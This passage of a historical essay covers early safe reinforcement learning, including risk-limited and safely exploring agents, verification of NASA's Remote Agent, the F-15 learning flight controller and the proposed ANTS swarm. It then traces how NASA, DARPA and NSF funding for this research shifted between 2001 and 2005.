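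The program provably finds the right values for its setting of κ, with probability 1, if it stores a separate estimate for every state and action. This guarantee covers the learning procedure, not how often the investor will lose money. Because κ is not a probability, the user must find a suitable setting by trial.

Control theorists penalised variable results differently, by passing the return through an exponential function before averaging. Neuneier and Mihatsch thought no learning program could do this without a model of the system. Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) nevertheless presented a version of Q-learning that did so for systems with finitely many states, and proved that it converges. Researchers are still developing risk-averse methods, such as those in Su, Hau and colleagues' *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

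An agent can be cautious about its return without being cautious about accidents. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they considered it inappropriate to measure an explosion that might kill people on the same scale. They also found that when a policy heads for disaster as fast as possible, its return can vary as little as when a policy heads for the goal as fast as possible, so an agent that only avoids variation has no reason to prefer the policy that heads for the goal.

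### Limiting the probability of an accident

A more direct method is to keep safety and reward apart. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the mathematics of minimising one cost while keeping others below fixed limits, for example maximising a network's throughput without exceeding a permitted delay. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), applied this approach to learning agents that might enter a "fatal" state, and the 2005 article with Wysotzki developed it further. They define the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as

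ρ(x) = Pr(the system ever enters an error state | it starts at x and follows π)

The agent should find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose probability of an error, ρ(x), is at most a limit ω chosen by the user. An agent can learn ρ in the same way as it learns a return, using a signal that is 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step. Because each run stops at the first error, the average total of this signal is exactly the probability of an error.

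Suppose that policy A has an expected return of 10 and an error risk of 5%, while policy B has a return of 8 and a risk of 1%. A limit of 2% rules out A, so the agent follows B, and it would do so even if A's return were 1,000. A weighted sum works differently. If ξ is the weight on the return, each policy's score is

ξ × return − risk

A scores 10ξ − 0.05 and B scores 8ξ − 0.01, which are equal at ξ = 0.02. At ξ = 0.03, A scores higher, 0.25 to 0.23. At ξ = 0.01, B scores higher, 0.07 to 0.05. The weight ξ sets how much extra return offsets one accident, which is 50 units at ξ = 0.02. A designer who gives the agent a large penalty for errors is setting the same trade-off without knowing what level of risk will result. This was Geibel and Wysotzki's main objection to penalties.

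Their own program still uses the weighted sum to search for a policy within the risk limit ω. It first sets the weight ξ to 0 and learns the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps, learning again each time, until the risk exceeds ω.

The search can miss the best policy. Suppose another policy, C, has a return of 8.4 and a risk of exactly 2%. C meets the risk limit and has a higher return than B, but no weight gives it the highest score, because B scores higher at weights below 0.02 and A scores higher at weights above it. An agent that can choose policies at random could get an even higher average return, 8.5, at the same 2% risk by following A in a quarter of its runs and B in the rest. Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best solution to such problems is often random, but they excluded random policies to keep the agent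 efficient and predictable.

One early test of a safe learning program used a grid of 36 squares, 11 of which were error states along two edges. One goal lay next to the errors and another in a safer corner, and each move had a 21% chance of going in the wrong direction. With a risk limit of 13%, the policy with the highest return exceeded the limit on two squares, but the program found a policy that stayed within it on all 25 non-error squares.

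A more realistic simulation involved a tank that feeds a distillation column. The agent had to keep the outflow near 0.8 while unpredictable inflows could push the tank's level out of its permitted range. Neuneier and Mihatsch's method failed here at every degree of caution, because a constant outflow of 0.8 earns a perfect return with no variation, whether or not the tank overflows. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their program with an engineering method that Li and colleagues had published in 2002, judging both by their average squared deviation from the desired outflow.

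| Method | Permitted risk 20% | Permitted risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned policy that reacts to the tank's level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned schedule fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The policy that reacts to the level did best in both cases, but it used information that Li's method, which fixes the schedule in advance, does not. Without that information, the learned policy did better than Li's method at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The great advantage of learning was that it applied to a wider range of problems. Li's method assumed linear equations and randomness that follows a bell curve. The learning program also handled a harder version of the problem that broke both assumptions and added limits on the concentrations of two substances. The lowest risk it achieved there was 6.2%, so it found no acceptable policy for a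 user who insisted on 5%.

Geibel and Wysotzki state that their method gives no guarantee in advance. The user can estimate the finished policy's risk only by running it, as Geibel and Wysotzki did 1,000 times for each policy in the comparison with Li. Even 1,000 runs without an accident would show only that the risk is probably below about 0.3%, which is not enough for a plant that could explode. For a finite system, discounting later accidents ensures that learning converges, but it also makes the method underestimate the true risk.

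### Staying safe while exploring

An agent may cause repeated accidents while learning a low-risk policy. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learns which states are errors by entering them, and each time it does, the run ends and a new one begins. That works in a simulation but not in a chemical plant. Perkins and Barto's guarantee, by contrast, covers the learning process as well as the final policy.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem at Siemens, with power plants in mind. They argued that the methods of Heger, Neuneier and Mihatsch, and Geibel either assume that the system's behaviour is known or tolerate bad states during exploration. The only earlier approach they knew of that explicitly dealt with exploration in dangerous settings relied on a teacher who already acted safely. Their own method starts from four definitions:

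- A step is *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal step from there.
- A state is *critical* if the agent can still avoid a fatal step but has at least one action that may cause one or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

Their simulated gas turbine shows why the second definition matters, because an agent that looked only at its current reward would learn of the danger too late. More fuel brings more power, but it can also cause a vibration, or "humming", that damages the turbine. At each step the agent may change the fuel level f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h is then multiplied by 2f unless it is already at its minimum, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5. At f = 0.9 and h = 4, the formula gives a reward of about 2.7,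 far above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, where the reward is about −2. Every other choice also leads to a fatal step within two moves.

Hans and colleagues gave the agent a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy brings the turbine back from a critical state to a safe one, and a plant's existing controller can often serve as this policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent tried an action and then handed over to the backup policy. The agent tries an action only if this estimate is high enough. It also explores in stages, trying all the apparently safe actions near its starting point before going further.

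In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule that raised the fuel at or below 0.4 and lowered it above that. In another, the agent learned a backup policy from 324 steps taken by a teacher. Neither experiment included a fatal step. The agent with the learned backup explored less because its weaker backup made more actions look dangerous. Policies that Hans and colleagues trained on the collected data earned average rewards between 1.13 and 1.17, compared with 1.17 for the best possible policy.

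The turbine experiment by Hans and colleagues is good evidence that safe exploration can yield enough data to learn from, but it does not prove the method safe. The agent estimates the safety function from its own limited experience, and an estimate that is too optimistic could permit a fatal action. Hans and colleagues left open how large such errors could be and how to handle systems with many variables. Their turbine had only two variables and no randomness, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant.

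### Which guarantees needed a known model?

The firmest guarantees came from methods that required the most knowledge of how the system responds to each action.

| Method | What it guaranteed | Safe during learning? | Known model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto | Reaches the target within a deadline, or eventually if there are random disturbances | Yes | Yes, plus a Lyapunov function |
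| Altman | Average costs within set limits | Not applicable: the policy is calculated, not learned | Yes |
| Heger | Best worst-case result once learning is complete | No | No |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch | Learning settles on the policy for the chosen degree of caution | No | No |
| Geibel and Wysotzki | No risk limit guaranteed in advance | No | No |
| Hans and colleagues | No proof; no fatal steps in two experiments | Intended | No, but a safe backup controller or a teacher |

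The guarantees that did not need a model were also generally limited to programs that store a separate value for each state and action, which is impossible for a machine with continuous positions and speeds. Such a machine needs an approximation, like a neural network, and Heger (1996) noted in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* that learning may then not converge on the correct values. Perkins and Barto's agents also used approximations, but this did not weaken their guarantee.

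Perkins and Barto acknowledged another problem with their method, which did not yet cover systems whose equations are uncertain. Safe learning on the real machine matters most for these systems, because a designer who knows the equations can let the agent learn in a simulation, where accidents do no harm, and install only the finished policy. They cited a 2000 thesis by R. M. Kretchmar that allowed for partly unknown systems, but only for certain kinds of system and learner. They suggested looking for a single Lyapunov function that works for a whole class of systems, so that an agent could safely learn which of them it was controlling, but they offered this as a conjecture and did not test it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues later brought Lyapunov functions into the constrained framework in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), aiming to keep agents safe both during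 training and in use.

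## Why did NASA need safe adaptive software, and what did it build?

A radio signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a spacecraft in trouble there cannot wait for instructions. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, gives this delay as one reason for the agency's interest in autonomous software. Another was the cost of having engineers monitor every spacecraft from the ground. Autonomous software does not have to learn, since it can handle new situations by reasoning from a fixed model of the spacecraft written by engineers before launch. Pecheur treats systems that keep improving their model during operation as a separate and more experimental approach. Of NASA's three best-known cases, one flew with fixed software, one learned in flight under tight restrictions, and one remained a proposal.

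### Remote Agent did not learn

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test a dozen new technologies, including an AI controller called Remote Agent. Its planner turned goals, such as photographing an asteroid, into a schedule of tasks. An executive program carried out the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone looked for failures and suggested repairs. The planner and Livingstone worked from models written by engineers. They could produce plans nobody had foreseen, but they did not change with experience.

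Remote Agent was still hard to test. Its executive ran several tasks at once, and some errors in such a program appear only if the tasks happen to interleave in a particular order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked part of the executive in 1997 with a model checker called SPIN. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took roughly 12 person-weeks. The checking took one more week. One of the two properties they checked had the same form as Gordon's response properties:

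□(condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

A task may rely on a condition, such as the camera being on. If that condition fails, the executive must eventually alert and stop every task that depends on it.

SPIN found five errors, and the programmers thought that testing would probably have missed them. One was in a monitoring program that sleeps until something changes:

1. The monitor checks all the conditions and finds nothing wrong.
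2. It looks at a counter of recent events, sees no new ones and prepares to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition fails and the counter goes up.
4. The monitor goes to sleep anyway and misses the failure.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was a gap between checking for events and going to sleep, the same mistake that SPIN had found in a different part of the executive in 1997. It had not shown up in more than 300 hours of tests on the flight testbed. The rest of the spacecraft was healthy. The operators interrupted the experiment, found the bug that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. They wrote a patch but never sent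 it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the problem very unlikely to recur.

Havelund's group then spent a weekend trying to find the bug without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another modelled them in Java and ran Java PathFinder, which at that time translated Java programs into SPIN's language. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that model checking can catch errors that survive long testing. The 1997 check could not have prevented the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after it ended. That check was also meant to evaluate the technology, not to approve Remote Agent for flight.

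The success led to better tools for verifying fixed software. Pecheur's group and Carnegie Mellon University built a translator that let engineers check Livingstone models without learning a model checker's language. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, and the model checker could check the model's roughly 10⁵⁰ states in under a minute. Pecheur called advance verification "problematic" for systems that change their own behaviour. He suggested checking the affected parts before each change takes effect, much like Gordon's reverification, but only as a possible solution, and Remote Agent itself did not need it.

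### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA had a stronger reason to want flight controllers that learn. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber when the angle of its wings changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft too unstable for its control system. Controllers usually adapt through gain scheduling, in which engineers work out settings for many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer looks up the right ones. Jacklin points out that damage can take infinitely many forms, so no list of settings can cover them all.

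The Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) was a project to give a modified F-15 fighter neural networks that could compensate for damage. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California introduced learning gradually:

- In 1999 and 2002 the aircraft flew with a network that engineers had trained in advance and that did not learn in flight.
- In the summer of 2003 a second network learned in flight, but the computer only recorded its output and did not use it to control the aircraft.
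- In 2006 a network of a different design learned in flight, and its output helped to move the control surfaces.

*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that engineers had trained the first network on data for the wrong engine nozzles and noticed only after the 1999 flights. They left the mistake in place for the 2003 flights to see whether the learning software would detect it. The software detected it and changed one of the aerodynamic values by more than half. Simulations with the corrected values predicted better handling.

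The 2006 controller compared the aircraft's movements with a reference model of how it should respond to the pilot. If the difference was large enough, the network adjusted its parameters, here called weights, 80 times a second by a rule of the form

change in weight = −G × (error × input + damping) × dt

where G sets the speed of learning, dt is the time step of 0.0125 seconds, and the damping term restrains the growth of the weights. The network ignored errors up to 120% of those that engineers had seen in simulated flights without a failure, so that it would not keep adapting to trivial ones.

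*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a Lyapunov proof that the neural network's weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds. The proof did not show that they would settle on good values, so the team also restricted what the network could do. The network ran on a single research computer, separate from the aircraft's four-channel flight control system. If the aircraft left a permitted range, for example by flying below 15,000 feet or above 35,000, the conventional controller took over automatically.

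In one series of tests, the computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that mainly control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that pitch control was generally better with the network, but there was a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rolling from side to side.

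Another series made the aircraft less stable by reversing the normal movement of its canards, the small wings in front of the main ones. Bosworth measured two safety margins in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. The gain margin is how much weaker the controller's response could become before the aircraft lost stability, converted here from decibels to a percentage. The phase margin is how much extra delay the controller could tolerate, expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation.

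| Canard setting (more negative is worse) | Gain margin, no learning | Gain margin, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

Learning clearly helped, especially when the simulated failure was severe. But Bosworth calculated the margins as if the weights had stayed constant, when they kept changing. When the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre at −1.50, one weight reached its permitted limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but only because the network kept strengthening the controller's response. This reduced a different safety margin, at high frequencies, and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The network learned only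 from tracking errors and had no measure of stability, so it could keep improving the tracking while making the aircraft less safe. Bosworth suggested having the network learn from the stability margin as well.

### Why testing could not certify a learning controller

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve civil aircraft in the United States, in practice judged flight software by a standard called DO-178B. Developers had to specify what the software should do and define the tests before writing the code, then show that the finished program passed. Test results count as evidence about later flights only if the software behaves in service as it did during the tests. A learning controller may respond differently to the same input because of what it has learned since the tests.

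Learning software is still deterministic, so with the same inputs and starting conditions it will do the same thing again. V. Santhanam made this point in a talk cited by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. They accepted it, but replied that nobody can keep the starting conditions the same, because a pilot may switch the controller on or restart it at any point in a flight. From a different start, or with slightly different sensor noise, the program may learn a different solution. Developers would therefore have to show that learning always leads to an acceptable result, and within seconds if the aircraft is out of control.

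Testing every case is impossible. The three networks on the F-15 in 2006 had 23 weights in total. Testing every combination of just five values per weight would take 5²³ runs, or about 12 million billion, at a single speed and altitude. Yet certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion for a system with no backup.

Jacklin went through 25 areas of DO-178B and judged six of them harder for adaptive software, including requirements, verification plans and test cases. He also described several technical obstacles:

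- When a controller works well, its errors become so small that the program may start learning from sensor noise. Engineers can disturb the aircraft slightly to give the program something to learn from, but then it flies less smoothly.
- Fast learning can cause oscillations, and slow learning may come too late to save the aircraft.
- A common safeguard is to run two independently written programs and compare them. Two learning controllers may reach the same result by different routes, so a disagreement between them doesn't reveal a fault.
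- Damage changes the aircraft, so a Lyapunov proof about the intact one may no longer apply in exactly the situation the controller is for.

In Jacklin's view, developers could either narrow the controller's job until tests could cover it or monitor the controller in flight. Gupta and Schumann chose monitoring in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. Their program computes a range around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. In their simulations, the range was narrow for an undamaged aircraft, much wider after a control surface jammed, and widest when the damage brought the aircraft close to losing stability. On Dryden's F-15 simulator, Jacklin and colleagues saw the range widen after a canard failure and narrow again as the network adapted.

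This kind of warning is useful, but it measures how precisely the network has estimated its correction, not whether the aircraft is safe. A network could very precisely estimate a correction that improves tracking but reduces stability, as happened on the F-15. The tool also can't regain control of an aircraft that the conventional controller can't fly.

The formal methods group took some interest in the problem. *Proceedings 3rd NASA/IEEE Workshop on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems* (Hinchey, Rash and colleagues, 2004) includes a paper by Yan Liu and others on verification and validation of embedded adaptive systems. Three of its five authors had already published an analysis of neural network stability in adaptive flight control. But no other title in the workshop's contents list mentions adaptive systems.

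No learning flight controller had yet been certified for civil use when Rushby (2008) argued in *Runtime Certification* that systems that change while running require an overhaul of the basic framework for certification. Earlier that year, he had begun a three-year project under NASA's programme on damage-resistant aircraft to develop safety cases for adaptive systems (*How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*). A safety case is a structured argument that developers have found and controlled the hazards. In a later study for NASA, Rockwell Collins and SIFT still described civil certification as based on the idea that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

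NASA wanted safe learning enough to put a learning network in control of a crewed aircraft, the F-15. But the demand came from a research programme. Jacklin noted that such programmes restrict the conditions of each flight to demonstrate a concept quickly, and leave the certifiable version to future developers. Airlines and manufacturers had little reason to pay for methods to verify a product they could not yet put into service.

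### A swarm that might have learned

Chien (2002) gave an invited talk at the 2002 symposium on safe learning agents, *Learning Space Exploration Agents*, about the opportunities and challenges of spacecraft that learn. The most ambitious proposal was the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), which would send about 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing around a kilogram, to the asteroid belt. *A Survey of Formal Methods for Intelligent Swarms* (Rouff, Truszkowski and colleagues, 2004) describes a division of labour modelled on an insect colony. About 80% of the spacecraft would be workers with one instrument each. Rulers would decide which asteroids to study, and messengers would relay information between the other spacecraft and Earth.

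NASA had not decided whether or how the swarm would learn. It was considering neural networks and genetic algorithms, as well as planners that don't need to learn. Rouff and colleagues warned that initially identical spacecraft might learn different things in different places and even develop different goals. The whole swarm's behaviour would then keep changing, possibly while it was out of contact with Earth.

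Even without learning, the swarm was far too large for an ordinary model checker. If each of the 1,000 spacecraft had only two states, the swarm would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10³⁰¹. The largest system Gordon had mentioned had 10¹²⁰. Designers also had to worry about emergent behaviour, patterns that arise from many simple interactions without any member of the swarm planning them.

The survey covered about 20 approaches in four groups:

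- Process algebras describe how programs that run at the same time exchange messages. The best known is Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP).
- Model-oriented methods, such as finite-state machines and Petri nets, describe a system's states and how it moves between them.
- Logics state what must be true of a system, for example over time or about an agent's beliefs and intentions.
- The remaining approaches included game theory and "artificial physics", which treats agents like particles that exert forces on each other.

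CSP had an advantage at Goddard, the NASA centre that ran the study. Rouff, Rash and Hinchey describe in *Experience Using Formal Methods for Specifying a Multi-Agent System* how the centre had built a prototype team of agents to run satellite ground operations, then turned to formal methods to look for timing errors in it. CSP can be used to prove that a group of programs will never deadlock, and SPIN's modelling language builds on it. But the survey notes that process algebras describe only communication and leave out everything else that happens inside a process. Learning happens inside the process, so a proof that two spacecraft can always exchange messages would not cover what either might learn to do.

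Rouff and colleagues assessed four methods, including CSP, specifically for emergent behaviour. They selected the most promising candidates but left it to future work to combine them and apply the combination to ANTS. They also acknowledged that NASA had little experience verifying this kind of mission.

ANTS never flew, so nobody had to verify a learning swarm. By 2004, Gordon had also turned to large groups of agents. Under the name Diana Spears, she co-wrote three papers for that year's FAABS workshop, none with a title that mentions learning. They were about robots that sweep an area like a gas, potential energy in groups of agents, and tracing chemical plumes.

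## Who paid for the work, and how secure was the money?

Most of the known money came from the US government, through the Navy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA. No known sponsor had a programme for safe learning agents. Researchers did the work under broader grants, or as part of a mission or product that needed some of it, so they had no dedicated budget when NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, changed their priorities between 2001 and 2005.

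### What the sponsors were buying

The Navy came closest to paying for safe learning itself. Gordon worked at its research laboratory, and her stated goal was to verify the behaviour of agents that learn. She acknowledges support from the Office of Naval Research and from a project called "Semantic Consistency", which was funded by a MURI, a Defense Department grant for university research that crosses disciplines. The Navy grant's number suggests that it dates from fiscal year 1999. The title "Semantic Consistency" refers to neither learning nor safety, and Gordon does not explain how her work fitted into that project.

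Perkins and Barto thank NSF for two grants and the University of Massachusetts for a fellowship that supported Perkins. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and a private fellowship in cognitive neuroscience also funded earlier stages of their research. Perkins and Barto do not say what the sponsors wanted, so it is unclear whether NSF chose to fund safe learning or a wider project on learning and control. The staffing was less secure than this list of sponsors suggests, because Sascha Engelbrecht, who started the research, was a postdoctoral researcher at the time, and Perkins was a doctoral student who finished his thesis in 2002.

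NASA's Goddard centre paid for meetings about agents in general. The idea came from Code 588, the branch behind the centre's satellite-operations agents. In their *Preface* to the first *Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems* (FAABS) proceedings, Rash, Rouff and colleagues (2001) thank Code 588 for financing the workshop, and the Naval Research Laboratory and DARPA for "active support", which may or may not have included money. In the 2004 FAABS volume, the editors thank Code 588 and another Goddard branch, Code 581 (the Software Engineering Laboratory), for financial support. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, was a sponsor and helped with organisation. The library record for the 2002 FAABS volume names no funder.

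The ten papers on AAAI's list for the 2002 symposium had more varied backing. Perkins and Barto presented their NSF-funded research there. In *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, Miller, Massey and Gardner described the "Driver Advocate", an in-house project at the electronics company Motorola that would monitor drivers' attention, decide how to warn them of danger and adapt to each person's habits. They considered an adaptation safe if it made drivers no more likely to choose wrongly than they would be without the system. They planned to run the old version of a program alongside each adapted one until they trusted the new version. Motorola wanted a product for cars, and safe learning was one of the problems it had to solve to build one.

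Only one of these projects is known to have asked a sponsor for money specifically to study safe learning. In *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, Bryson and Hauser (2001) proposed to model the limits on learning in cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys that keep reaching straight for food behind a transparent wall. They suspected that these limits help animals adapt without becoming unreliable, and wanted to build agents that could add new behaviour to their plans in the same cautious way. They told the organisers that their abstract summarised a funding proposal and that they would probably withdraw the abstract if they did not get the money. A fuller paper by Bryson appeared in 2002, but that does not show whether they won the grant. The funders of the other seven symposium papers are not yet known.

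| Funder | Recipient | Stated purpose | Date | Did it pay for safe learning as such? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, with the "Semantic Consistency" project | Gordon | Verify agents that learn | Paper published in 2000 | Largely, though the wider project's aims are unclear |
| NSF; University of Massachusetts | Perkins and Barto | Not given in the acknowledgement | Paper published in 2002 | Unclear |
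| Goddard Code 588, with support from the Naval Research Laboratory and DARPA | First FAABS workshop | Formal methods for agents | 2000 | No, a broader subject |
| Not named | Second FAABS workshop | The same | 2002 | Unclear |
| Goddard Codes 588 and 581; IEEE Computer Society | Third FAABS workshop | The same | 2004 | No, a broader subject |
| Motorola | Miller and colleagues | Reduce driver distraction | 2002 | No, a product that needed it |
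| Unnamed sponsor, decision pending | Bryson and Hauser | Let agents add new behaviour safely | 2001 | Yes, if the sponsor agreed |
| NASA's programme on damage-resistant aircraft | John Rushby | Safety cases for adaptive systems | From 2008 | Yes, within an aircraft programme |

None of the acknowledgements gives an amount or an end date, so it is impossible to calculate how much anyone spent on safe learning in a given year or tell which researchers could count on funding for more than a year or two.

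### NASA moved its money to the next spacecraft

Early in the decade, NASA looked like a promising long-term sponsor. Cooke, who managed its research programme on artificial intelligence, described the plans in *An Overview of NASA's Intelligent Systems Program*. He feared that commercial pressure would limit computer science to small, quick advances. He argued that NASA could support the long-term research that companies no longer could, and that its difficult missions would let theorists test their ideas.

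Cooke shared Gordon's concern about unforeseen events. He compared writing a rule for every event to raising a child on instructions such as never to throw rocks at anyone. A child who learned to treat others as he wished to be treated would cope better with new situations, and Cooke thought spacecraft also needed guiding principles. But none of the programme's four research areas was specifically about proving that a system would stay within safe limits. The areas were autonomy, cooperation between humans and computers, data analysis, and new forms of computing such as quantum computers.

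The programme gradually became part of NASA's plans for human exploration. By 2004, NASA had placed much of its computing research, including Intelligent Systems, under its Exploration Systems Enterprise. A study by Galois (2004) assessed NASA's automated planning research by how well it met the agency's expected needs over the next five to ten years. According to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division History*, the agency moved the main AI division at Ames into a new Exploration Technology Directorate in April 2005.

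At first, NASA's research funding looked promising. Its *Appropriation Summary* gives $677 million for exploration research and technology in fiscal year 2004 and $696 million in 2005. For 2006, NASA requested $919 million, almost a third more. But it then decided to have its next crewed spacecraft ready by 2012 instead of 2014, and took much of the money for this from research.

The decision came on 28 October 2005, four weeks into the 2006 fiscal year. Forehand (2005), in *NASA Realigns Research and Technology to Accelerate CEV/CLV*, circulated the details (the initials stand for the crew vehicle and its launch rocket). NASA moved $785 million for that year from research to the new vehicles. It had already identified $292 million in a budget amendment and now added $493 million:

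- $243 million from research on astronauts' health and life support
- $174 million from exploration technology
- $76 million from nuclear power and propulsion

The technology cut ended 80 tasks. NASA had planned to spend $206 million on them in 2006, but ending them early cost $32 million. The list of projects to terminate included "Verification and Validation for Autonomous Systems", at $2.9 million, and "A Model of Options and Costs for Reliable Autonomy", at $1.2 million. Two more concerned dependable space software and safety-critical Java programs. Together, the four would have received $10.2 million that year, about 4% of the value of all the cancelled contracts and projects. It is unclear from their titles whether any of the systems would have learned, but methods for learning systems might have grown out of this kind of work. NASA stopped the projects because it now wanted technology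 for near-term use, not because they had failed.

NASA continued to support verification. Under the same plan, NASA Ames Research Center was to develop verification tools for the new launch rocket. A 2005 Ames brochure still listed robust software engineering as a research area, citing the needs of missions to the Moon and Mars. In 2009 NASA gave an award to Java PathFinder, the model checker that had found Remote Agent's deadlock. NASA therefore still had reason to support verification tools for ordinary software, but it could more easily postpone research on verifying more autonomous systems.

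It is less clear what happened to the Intelligent Systems programme itself. In December 2005, Coughlan (2005) reported in *NASA Intelligent Systems Project* that the project had completed three major milestones. A robot could place an instrument on a distant surface after a single round of commands, the Mars rover teams had a shared planning and data system, and researchers had built key parts of an automated system for analysing satellite observations. All three were new capabilities, not safety methods. Coughlan wrote about the project's role in the past tense, which may mean that it had reached its planned end or that it had lost its money in October.

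### DARPA decided that agent research had matured

The change at DARPA began earlier. The House Committee on Science's hearing record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), includes figures that DARPA compiled for the Senate. The agency's total spending on computer science rose by 7% between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, but the universities' share fell every year, from 39% to 21%.

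| DARPA's computer science spending | 2001 | 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | $546 million | $583 million | |
| Universities | $214 million | $123 million | |
| *Universities, by subject:* | | | |
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The work moved from research to building supercomputers |
| Information security | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became classified |
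| Unconventional threats, such as terrorism | $11–12 million | None | Congress ended the programme |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The research had matured and moved into military applications |

DARPA's fifth reason was growth in classified computing programmes, from which universities received nothing.

The cut to intelligent software, about a fifth of the universities' total loss, matters most here because much of that money had gone to research on software agents. DARPA explained the cut by saying that the early research had succeeded and the military was now building the results into its command networks. This is plausible for software agents in general but not for safe learning agents, because Gordon's method still had major gaps. Computer scientists objected more broadly that new areas still needed plenty of basic research. The Computing Research Association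 (CRA) reported that these scientists took DARPA's answer as a concession.

Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, rejected the criticism. He told the House Committee on Science that the agency had made no decision to move money away from universities and that its funding at a sample of them had stayed roughly level. He concluded that computer science must have lost ground to projects that combined several disciplines. He also complained that the critics never said what research was not being done.

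DARPA did not budget by discipline, so to produce these figures its staff had to decide which of more than 400 projects counted as computer science. They could count a university's money only if the university held the main contract. In 2003, universities received about $75 million more as subcontractors, in all subjects combined. The real fall was therefore probably smaller than the table shows, but DARPA did not dispute that the money for intelligent software at universities had dropped.

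DARPA was still interested in machines that learn, and was increasing its spending on "cognitive computing", which included computers that would learn about their users. One programme would build personal software assistants, much like those of Electric Elves, to help commanders adapt their plans. Tether said that learning computers would reduce the number of people the military needed, and quoted Bill Gates's view that such a computer would be worth more than ten Microsofts. A researcher could probably have won funding for an agent that learned, but would have had to justify it mainly by what the agent could do.

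NSF was the obvious alternative for researchers who lost DARPA money, but applications to its computing directorate more than doubled between 2000 and 2004. The directorate's success rate fell from 31% in 1999 to 16% in 2004, the lowest of any NSF directorate. Perkins and Barto's grant numbers have the prefix of NSF's electrical engineering division, so that rate may not have applied to them.

DARPA's remaining grants also became less suited to slow theoretical work. Researchers complained that the agency now decided every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project. Gordon's full method appeared two years after her first results, so a review at 18 months would have come too early.

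### Did the papers stop when the money did?

Papers did not become rarer in any of the three groups soon after funding fell, which suggests that cuts did not end the research.

Gordon's work on reverification peaked before any known funding cut. She published her main paper in 2000 and left the Naval Research Laboratory in 2001, four years before NASA's reorganisation. She arrived at a university just as DARPA was cutting its support for university computer science, which may have made it harder to build a research group, but there is no record that DARPA had paid for reverification. She may have lost the Navy's money when she changed jobs, but her acknowledgement does not show how long that support was due to last.

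Interest in learning also faded at the FAABS workshops while they still had financial support. Two Goddard branches were contributing money in April 2004, compared with one in 2000, yet only one title mentioned adaptive systems, and it was not one of Gordon's. NASA cut its exploration research 18 months later.

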